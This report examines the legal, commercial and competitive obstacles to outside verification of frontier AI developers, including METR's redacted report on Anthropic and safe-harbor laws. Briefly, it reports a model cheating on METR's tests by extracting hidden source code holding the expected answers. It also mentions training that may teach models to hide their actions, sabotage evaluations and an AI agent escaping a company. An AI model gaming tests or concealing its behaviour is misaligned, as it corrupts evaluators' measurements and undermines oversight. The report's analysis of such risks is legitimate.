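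A check may also help a company get insurance. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $100 million claim, an insurer must charge at least $2 million a year. If a check leads to repairs that halve the risk, the insurer can charge $1 million less. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want governments that buy frontier AI to require the developer to have explicit cover for those risks. More developers would then need insurance, and insurers could ask for an audit first.

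An outside check can also count against the company when it buys insurance. An insurer that learns of a serious fault may raise the price or refuse to cover that fault. If the company hides the evaluator's warning in its application, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy when a claim arrives.

### How a check can hurt

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind, the plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that the company had known its fuel system was vulnerable. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment, and the judge cut this to $3.5 million. Plaintiffs could use an evaluator's warning the same way against an AI firm. California allows punitive damages when a company consciously disregards other people's safety, and a written warning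 is good evidence that the company knew of the danger.

Plaintiffs can get much more than the published report. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can subpoena outsiders such as evaluators. A confidentiality contract doesn't override a subpoena. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report wouldn't by themselves keep the redacted evidence from a plaintiff, though a judge could limit who saw any trade secrets in it.

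Legal privilege protects some documents from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including some work by experts who help a lawyer give it. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a fault by telling its lawyer about it. A separate rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither rule protects a published audit, because it isn't confidential and its purpose is to inform the public.

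Legal privilege may not protect a report even if the firm never publishes it. After a breach of customer data at the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

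Some companies have asked courts for a broader privilege for candid self-criticism, with little success. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews. It said companies already have good reasons to do such reviews, such as avoiding lawsuits.

A developer could commission a private review through its lawyers and publish nothing. It would get advice but no public credit, and if it later relied on the review in court, it would probably have to disclose related material too. It could also avoid testing altogether, which would make conscious disregard harder to prove, but it could still be found negligent for missing dangers that a reasonable company would have found.

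### What regulators and investors can use

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents before it files a case. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that it did this to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC can act against deceptive marketing, so if a company advertised a model as safe while it held an evaluator's report to the contrary, the advertisement and the report together could support a case.

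The FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations. Nothing public shows whether those organizations include evaluators, but METR and others hold material that would interest the agency. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands don't mean that either company broke the law. If the FTC won or settled a case, it could require outside checks, since it has often required companies to hire independent assessors for up to 20 years in privacy settlements.

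Anthropic took on further duties when it listed its shares in November. A listed company must report regularly on its business and its main risks. It doesn't have to reveal every safety problem, but it can't leave out facts when the omission makes an important statement misleading. The rule for the prospectus, the document offering the shares for sale, is stricter because investors can sue the company over a materially misleading one without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

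Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows how an internal warning can become evidence in such a case. In 2018 its leaders received a memo about a flaw that had exposed users' data on the social network Google+. Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let the investors' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

An outside verifier's report could serve the same purpose as that memo. The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report would be weak evidence, because the public statement was accurate and came before the listing. But if a verifier found a larger gap in something Anthropic told its shareholders, the shareholders could use the finding to sue.

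### Legal protection in return for verification

Some legislators have proposed protecting companies from lawsuits if they accept outside checks. The most generous proposal was the first version of California's SB 813, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Private organizations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a full defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

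The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but puts it on the road anyway, where it kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could sue neither that company nor the developer. The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. Trial lawyers argued that courts could already give companies credit for meeting good standards. Business groups opposed the bill too, partly because terms such as "heightened care" were vague.

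In response, the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. The bill stalled in 2025, and later versions no longer included the presumption, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, offers developers very little protection. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts could probably have considered such an audit anyway. The wording doesn't favor the developer, so a plaintiff could presumably point to a critical audit. The trade association BSA still objected that a California-specific scheme was premature, while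 OpenAI supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Other states have taken up the idea of "independent verification organizations," the final California law's term for its certifiers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot with up to five of them. A company can show a court that its model passed, but only when a private party sues over an injury or property damage of the kind the verifier checked for. It can't use the result against the state attorney general. Fathom calls this "evidentiary support" and expects it to attract companies. Ohio's HB 628 would go much further, as Maisva (2026) explains in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*. A plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence both that the company had misbehaved in one of several listed ways and that the misbehavior had caused the injury. The objections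 to California's presumption are stronger here because the plaintiff would have more to prove.

| Measure | What the company does | What it gets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, first version | Has its model certified | A full defense, except for intentional misconduct | Abandoned in 2025 |
| California SB 813, final version | Has an audit that follows state standards | The court may weigh the audit | Law; state criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
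| Connecticut pilot | Passes verification and makes any required fixes | Can use the result as evidence in some private suits | Law; begins in 2027 and ends in June 2030 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Passes verification for a specific risk | A strong presumption against liability | Not law; sent to a committee in February 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publishes documents about its model | Immunity for some errors in professional use | Not law; lapses in early January unless passed |

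Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Illinois's new law instead requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) notes that the Illinois attorney general can read the audit reports, so developers there must pay for a document that the state could use against them.

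The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits in return for disclosure, without involving an outside verifier. A developer would publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, along with the instructions that shape the model's behavior. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. It would also have to tell professionals such as doctors and lawyers about known faults, and update the documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new one. In return, it would be immune from suits over errors the model made while a professional used it to serve a client, unless the developer had acted recklessly or willfully.

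In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator denied that the RISE Act would grant blanket immunity, arguing that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. But a doctor can't inspect a model the way its developer can, and the bill would not require anyone independent to check the published documents. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors.

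"Safe harbor" can also mean protection for researchers against the company. Someone who tries to make a model misbehave may break its terms of use, lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to punish research done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support this kind of protection for auditors who follow best practices. It makes faults easier to find but does not protect the company when a fault hurts someone.

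### What happened with environmental audits

American factories have faced a similar choice for decades. A company that audits its own pollution may find violations, and the report can help regulators or neighbors prove a case against it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has responded since 1995 by reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations.

An EPA penalty has one part based on how serious the violation was and another that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules. The agency waives all of the first part if the company meets nine conditions. For example, the company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, report it within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. If the company meets every condition except systematic discovery, the agency reduces the first part by 75%. If the first part were $100,000 and the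 second $40,000, the company would pay $40,000 with the full waiver, $65,000 with the 75% reduction and $140,000 with neither. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and it does not protect companies from private lawsuits.

In 1993 Oregon passed the first state law that made environmental audit reports privileged, and roughly half the states eventually adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. The EPA objected that privilege could hide evidence of pollution, and pressed several states to narrow their laws. A state privilege also doesn't bind federal courts when they hear claims under federal law, so a California privilege for AI audits would probably not stop the FTC from using those audits as evidence in such cases.

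The evidence that these protections work is mixed. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found that state audit laws had not increased the number of facilities doing audits. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves to the EPA if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for what they reported. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies also fear being caught.

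Companies may still keep quiet about their worst problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that self-reported violations tended to be more minor than those the EPA detected itself, and were often paperwork failures. Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance, though companies that meant to improve may have been more willing to report.

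AI companies have less to fear from regulators than factories do, because few rules define what counts as an unsafe model and inspectors rarely visit. A promise of lower penalties would therefore give them little reason to grant outside verifiers access. Protection from private lawsuits might be worth more to them, but the people their models injured would bear the cost.

### A warning that the company ignores

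Suppose an evaluator finds that a medical model sometimes mistakes pounds for kilograms when calculating a child's dose, which more than doubles it. The evaluator tells the developer in writing to fix the fault. The developer releases the model on schedule, a doctor follows its advice, and a child is badly hurt.

Before the test, the developer thought this error occurred once in 100,000 doses. The evaluator found that it occurred once in 1,000. If doctors use the model for 10,000 doses before the next update, they will get about ten wrong answers. Suppose they catch eight, and each of the other two causes $5 million of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, while fixing the fault would delay the release by a month and cost $3 million. By Hand's formula, releasing the model without the fix was careless. With the developer's earlier estimate, the expected loss would have been only $100,000,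 so the release could have looked reasonable.

Without a safe harbor, the family can obtain the warning and use it to prove that the developer knew about the fault, which could also lead to punitive damages. Under the California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, the developer can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the doctor should have noticed, and a jury might divide the blame. Without an evaluator, the family would have had to prove that a careful developer would have found the fault itself.

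Suppose the model had passed verification for dosing errors before the evaluator discovered the fault, and its certificate was still valid when the child was hurt. Under the first version of SB 813, the developer would win unless the family proved intentional misconduct. The Senate committee read that version as protecting the doctor too, so the family might recover nothing. Under the amended 2025 version, the family could use the warning to overcome the presumption of due care. The final California law would let the jury weigh the audit along with the other evidence.

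In Connecticut, the developer couldn't use its verification as evidence, because it hadn't made a required fix. In Ohio, the family would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had ignored the required fix and that this had caused the injury. The written instruction would make the first point easy to prove. If the evaluator had described the fault without requiring a fix, the family would probably have to show that the developer had been reckless or had broken some other condition of its verification.

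Under the RISE Act, the developer might keep its immunity if it had clearly told doctors about the fault, unless a court found the release reckless. If the developer kept its immunity, the family would have to rely on a claim against the doctor. The developer would not qualify for immunity if it had kept quiet about the fault.

The result changes if the developer spends the $3 million, fixes the fault and has the evaluator test the model again. If a different, unforeseen dosing error later hurts a child, the evaluator's reports are evidence that the developer looked for problems and acted on what it learned. Ohio's presumption would probably hold, and a jury in California or Connecticut could count the verification in the developer's favor. If a developer intends to release on schedule whatever the evaluator finds, an outside evaluation mostly adds to the evidence against it.

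## What could a rival learn from a verifier's work?

A company that gives a verifier access has to consider competitors as well as plaintiffs. A trade secret is information that is valuable because rivals don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company can share a trade secret with a verifier under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection. But once the secret appears in a public report, that protection ends and any rival can use it.

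### Secrets that bear on risk

Many of the facts that would help a rival are also facts a verifier needs.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Why a verifier might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Copy a technique without paying for the failed experiments | Some methods may teach a model to hide what it is doing |
| Training data | Buy or build similar data | The data may cover dangerous biology, or include the safety tests themselves |
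| Computing plans | Guess the size and date of the next model | They show whether the company is keeping a promise to slow down |
| Research results | Skip the dead ends | They may reveal a weakness that the company knows about and hasn't fixed |
| Pace of internal progress | Decide whether to rush its own release | It affects how long outsiders would have to prepare for a dangerous model |

In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

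Even a hint could save a rival a lot of money. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for improving its training, knows that one of them works, and must spend $20 million to test each. Testing them one at a time would take 5.5 tests on average and cost $110 million. A report that identified the right idea would cut this to $20 million, saving $90 million. A report that only ruled out five of the ideas would cut the average cost to $60 million, saving $50 million. So if a redaction removes the name of a technique but leaves in a description of the problem it solved, the rival could still get more than half of the secret's value.

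Some of what rivals learn from each other is good for everyone. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private. They mostly learn about each other's safety work from published papers and reports, which rarely give enough detail for another company to copy a method. A company should be happy for rivals to copy how it monitors its AI agents, but not how it trains them. However, a good explanation of the monitoring may have to describe the training.

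### How a secret could get out

Publication is the easiest route for a company to control, because it can read the text first. Until recently, companies seem to have made only minor cuts. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions. In March 2026, METR also reviewed the redactions to a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave METR the full version, and METR (2026) assessed whether the cuts in the public version had a reasonable scope and justification.

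People are harder to control. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are all based in California, where the law voids almost any contract that stops someone from joining a competitor. An evaluator who left METR for a rival developer would still owe Anthropic confidentiality, but it would be hard to police how they used what they remembered. Six METR employees add little to the risk that companies already run with their own employees, who know far more and change jobs often. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its secrets before taking a job at OpenAI. But the METR employees don't own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if a leak damaged it.

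Verifiers also work for several rivals at once, and they could pass on a secret without meaning to. An evaluator who has seen one company fix a problem may ask the next company a pointed question about it, which gives that company a hint. METR could use a separate team for each company, but a team can tell that a company's monitoring is unusually weak only if it knows what the others do.

The last route is theft from the verifier. A thief who can't break into the AI companies themselves may try a nonprofit that holds information about four of them. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026, which it described in an update at the end of August (METR, 2026).

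The first began in March, when a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server that anyone on the internet could reach, behind a Google login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that an app on the server, which an AI had largely written, exposed a key to METR's account for using public models. The thieves ran up $600,000 in charges with it. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so the nonprofit did not lose that much money. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that nobody noticed for weeks.

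In May attackers probed METR's public systems more methodically. They tried to phish its staff and to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. That attempt failed, and METR called both incidents near-misses that it believes exposed no sensitive information. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public applications from its internal systems and started watching for unusual use of its keys.

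The thieves in March apparently wanted free computing, and the key gave access only to public models. But the mistake behind the theft was ordinary, and a company could reasonably ask what would have happened if the server had held notes on an unreleased model. Anthropic had already begun its deep-access work with METR when METR published the update, and it continued that work. The company laptops Anthropic gave METR's staff in October probably reduce this risk, because material that stays on Anthropic's systems can't be stolen from METR's.

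### Fired over a shared document

Employees can get into trouble for consulting outsiders. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the company's team for controlling very capable AI, and Izmailov had also worked on safety.

Aschenbrenner gave his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he had written a document about the safety and security measures future AI would need, removed anything sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He described this as normal practice at the company. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the real reason was a memo he had sent to board members, which warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to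 stop foreign spies.

OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The company has a reasonable point that an employee can't decide alone which of its plans are secret. A planning date belongs in the table above because a rival could use it. An outside safety researcher would also want to know it, and three years later it looks fairly harmless.

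Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the document and the company's records. Either way, an employee who remembers the case will be careful about what they tell a verifier unless the company has clearly said they may talk. That makes it more valuable than it might seem that Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak openly with METR, and it makes OpenAI's list of approved employees more of an obstacle.

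### What the companies asked for and what they got

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals.

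The talks covered two ways to prevent this. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators. That might deter someone from copying files, but few employees would admit to a problem in front of a watching colleague. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this rule applied to whole organizations, each developer would need its own evaluator, and there are too few good ones. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule can only apply to individuals.

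Anthropic's terms, announced two days after the Reuters story, let it require narrow redactions but give it no veto over METR's reports. OpenAI's November agreements also leave the conclusions to the assessors, but they give the company more safeguards. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Assessors can have OpenAI confirm in writing what its staff tell them informally. The agreements also include cooling-off periods, which are commonly used to keep someone who has just seen one company's secrets from moving straight to work involving a competitor.

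Delaying publication can serve the public better than redacting, because readers eventually see the whole text. A delay suits secrets that expire, such as a release date, but it is a bad way to handle a warning about a model that people are already using. Attestation keeps the assessor from relying on a careless remark, but it also gives the company a chance to soften an accurate one.

METR published an approach on October 14 under which it will accept limits like these as long as it can tell readers whether they affected its findings. This is sensible because the company keeps its secret and readers know when to be skeptical. It works less well when even describing the limits would reveal the secret, a problem METR ran into at Anthropic within weeks.

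### The evidence missing from METR's November report

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better ones, progress could become too fast for anyone outside the company to respond to. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, the company's forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

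Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The part of the case that readers can follow relies on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

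The secret data mattered to this estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much harder to believe.

METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed. This judgment was subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend weeks waiting for a training run to finish.

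Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether any are likely to slow the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. As a result, readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

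Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it. In March, METR had been able to assess Anthropic's redactions as an outsider, but this time the redacted report was METR's own, and nobody else could judge whether the cuts were too broad.

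### Parliament asks for the full text

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report. He gave the company a week to provide it or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify. White described this as a trade-off that the company was still assessing,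 but did not address the redactions individually.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of print but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

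Anthropic has a good case against publishing the evidence. If METR is right, the removed pages may show which parts of AI research a company can hand over to AI and which expected obstacles turned out not to matter. A rival that read them could speed up its own research too, and it might have weaker safeguards. Everyone, including people with no stake in Anthropic's profits, would then have less time to prepare for more capable systems. Companies would also be less willing to give verifiers access if they expected to lose control of what they had shown them. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

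The company also has some reason to worry about giving a committee a confidential copy. Commons committees decide for themselves what evidence to publish, and parliamentary privilege protects them from being sued for it. In 2018 another committee compelled a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, then published about 250 pages of them.

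But the reason Anthropic gave in its letter was that other developers might benefit. Byrne's request for a confidential copy addresses that concern, because members of Parliament don't train AI models. The committee can also point out that Anthropic wants new laws. White's letter mentions Amodei's proposal for a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Lawmakers can't set a sensible limit, or tell whether a proposed one would slow Anthropic down at all, without knowing how fast its research is moving and why. If they have to take the company's word for this, the company has a lot of influence over the law that will bind it.

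Cotra argues more broadly that showing the evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic is some reassurance, but a less scrupulous evaluator could write the same sentence about redacted evidence.

Anthropic has the better argument about publication, but the committee's is stronger on a confidential reading, since the company could let a few members, or specialists from UK AISI, read the full text under supervision without taking a copy. If it refused that too, its concern about other developers would seem a much less convincing explanation.

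The committee can do little to compel disclosure. It has a formal power to send for documents, but the Commons has not fined anyone for defying it since 1666, and most of the people who know what is in the report are in California. The US Congress has more power because it can subpoena an American company and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress do so.

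### Checking without learning the secret

A supervised reading room is a simple way to show someone secret material while limiting what they can take away. American courts have used this method for years in software disputes. One side's experts read the other side's code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a limited number of pages. The court may also bar them from some kinds of work for competitors for a while afterwards.

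This protects large secrets much better than small ones. Nobody can memorize a model's weights, which run to hundreds of billions of numbers or more. But in the example of the ten ideas, the whole secret is which idea works, and a visitor could remember that after one glance. A room also does little to stop the company from learning about the verifier, because the room's supervisor can see which files the verifier opens and guess what the verifier suspects.

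Alternatively, the company can keep the model in-house. It can run tests written by the verifier on its own machines and share only the results or, more loosely, let the verifier check its methods. METR did the latter in 2025 for experiments on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, and published its recommendations along with the company's response.

If the company runs the tests itself, the verifier has to trust it to run the right tests on the right model and report every result. The verifier also has to reveal its test questions, and the company could train its next model to pass them. The verifier can hold some questions back and ask them later through the model's ordinary interface, which would catch crude cheating.

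A company can use cryptography to prove which model gave an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the company can't later find different weights that match it. With each answer, the company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that the committed model produces this answer to this question and reveals nothing else. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights.

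Sun, Li and Zhang showed in *zkLLM* (2024) that this is possible for a language model with 13 billion weights. Generating a proof took up to 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Frontier models are far larger, and an evaluation may involve many thousands of answers, so a company could probably prove only a random sample of them. That may be enough, because if a company swapped the model for 5% of its answers and the verifier demanded proofs for 100 answers chosen at random afterwards, the company would escape detection less than 1% of the time.

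Special hardware is much faster. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of exactly what they ran. But the verifier has to trust a chip that sits in the company's own building. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract its secret keys, then uses the keys to forge such statements.

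Even a perfect proof usually reveals the model's general design, though it hides the weights. The answers are also visible, and a rival could train its own model on them if they leaked. The proof shows only that the committed model gave the answers. It doesn't show that this is the company's most capable model, or that staff aren't using a different one internally.

None of these methods would have helped much with the November report. The evidence that Anthropic removed concerned its research and training, and METR needed people to explain what some of the numbers meant. A company could in principle prove that an internal figure was above a threshold without revealing it, but METR would still have had to decide whether that was the right figure to look at. The published conclusion is also useful to competitors, who now know that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and that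 AI probably did most of the work. That gives them a reason to spend more on AI researchers of their own.

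## How does competition between AI firms affect access?

The faster a company's rivals move, the more it loses by waiting for a verifier to finish. But competition can also push companies to give verifiers access, because none of them wants to look more careless than its rivals.

### What a week costs

In late November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to The Wall Street Journal. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to that, or $5 billion a year. If outside testing held up the launch, each week would cost:

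$5 billion ÷ 52 ≈ $96 million.

A delay of 20 business days, the period in the EU's Code of Practice, would cost about $385 million. METR charges companies nothing, so the delay could easily be the largest cost of giving it access.

The sum counts revenue rather than profit, and running the model would use up part of that revenue. On the other hand, it leaves out later losses from customers who sign with a rival during the delay and may stay there for years. Often there is no delay, because outsiders can test a model while the company finishes its own checks.

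Testing may also prevent the bigger loss of having to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days. Withdrawing the model in this example for that long would cost about $260 million, so a week's testing would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a withdrawal by 37 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from one week, though testing might also prevent lawsuits and accidents.

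The company also loses part of its lead. Dario Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company three months ahead would lose almost a third of its lead during a four-week test.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a "relatively short time" and with only simple software to help the model act as an agent. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported. A rushed test tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

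The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes got less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. This didn't really answer the complaint, since a company can have a good testing policy and still give outsiders too little time.

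miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects later figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. The table adds the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
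| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because the testers were looking for different things. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also a programming model in an existing series, so a shorter test may have been reasonable. But all four figures are under 20 business days.

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why testers need time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, and separating real successes from cheating is slow. OpenAI saved METR some time by updating its earlier answers to the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire.

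OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of that test. Sample contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also require assessors to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI has let METR say that a test was short, but the public record may still understate how often evaluators feel rushed.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

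Some companies' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

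Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company reasoned that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model will already explain how to attack a power station, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. This argument makes some sense for misuse but works badly for accidents inside a company, because an AI agent that escapes from OpenAI does its own damage however careless OpenAI's rivals are. A company therefore has much less excuse for cutting back outside checks on how it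 controls its agents.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 and the rival's 50, OpenAI could lower its own to 51 but no further. Without that condition, each company could use the other's latest cut in safeguards to justify its own.

To use such a clause honestly, a company needs to know how good its rival's safeguards are. It can test a released model from outside, but it can't see the rival's monitoring or security. An outside verifier at the rival could supply some of that information. Without one, the company has to guess, and it saves money if it assumes the rival's safeguards are weak.

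### When rivals match each other

In September 2026, competition instead pushed firms toward granting access, when Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge of employee-like access the same day. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support for Amodei's proposals, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), but public support commits a company to much less than a promise of access does.

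In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks good practices spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but it is plausible for a small field in which companies compete for the same people.

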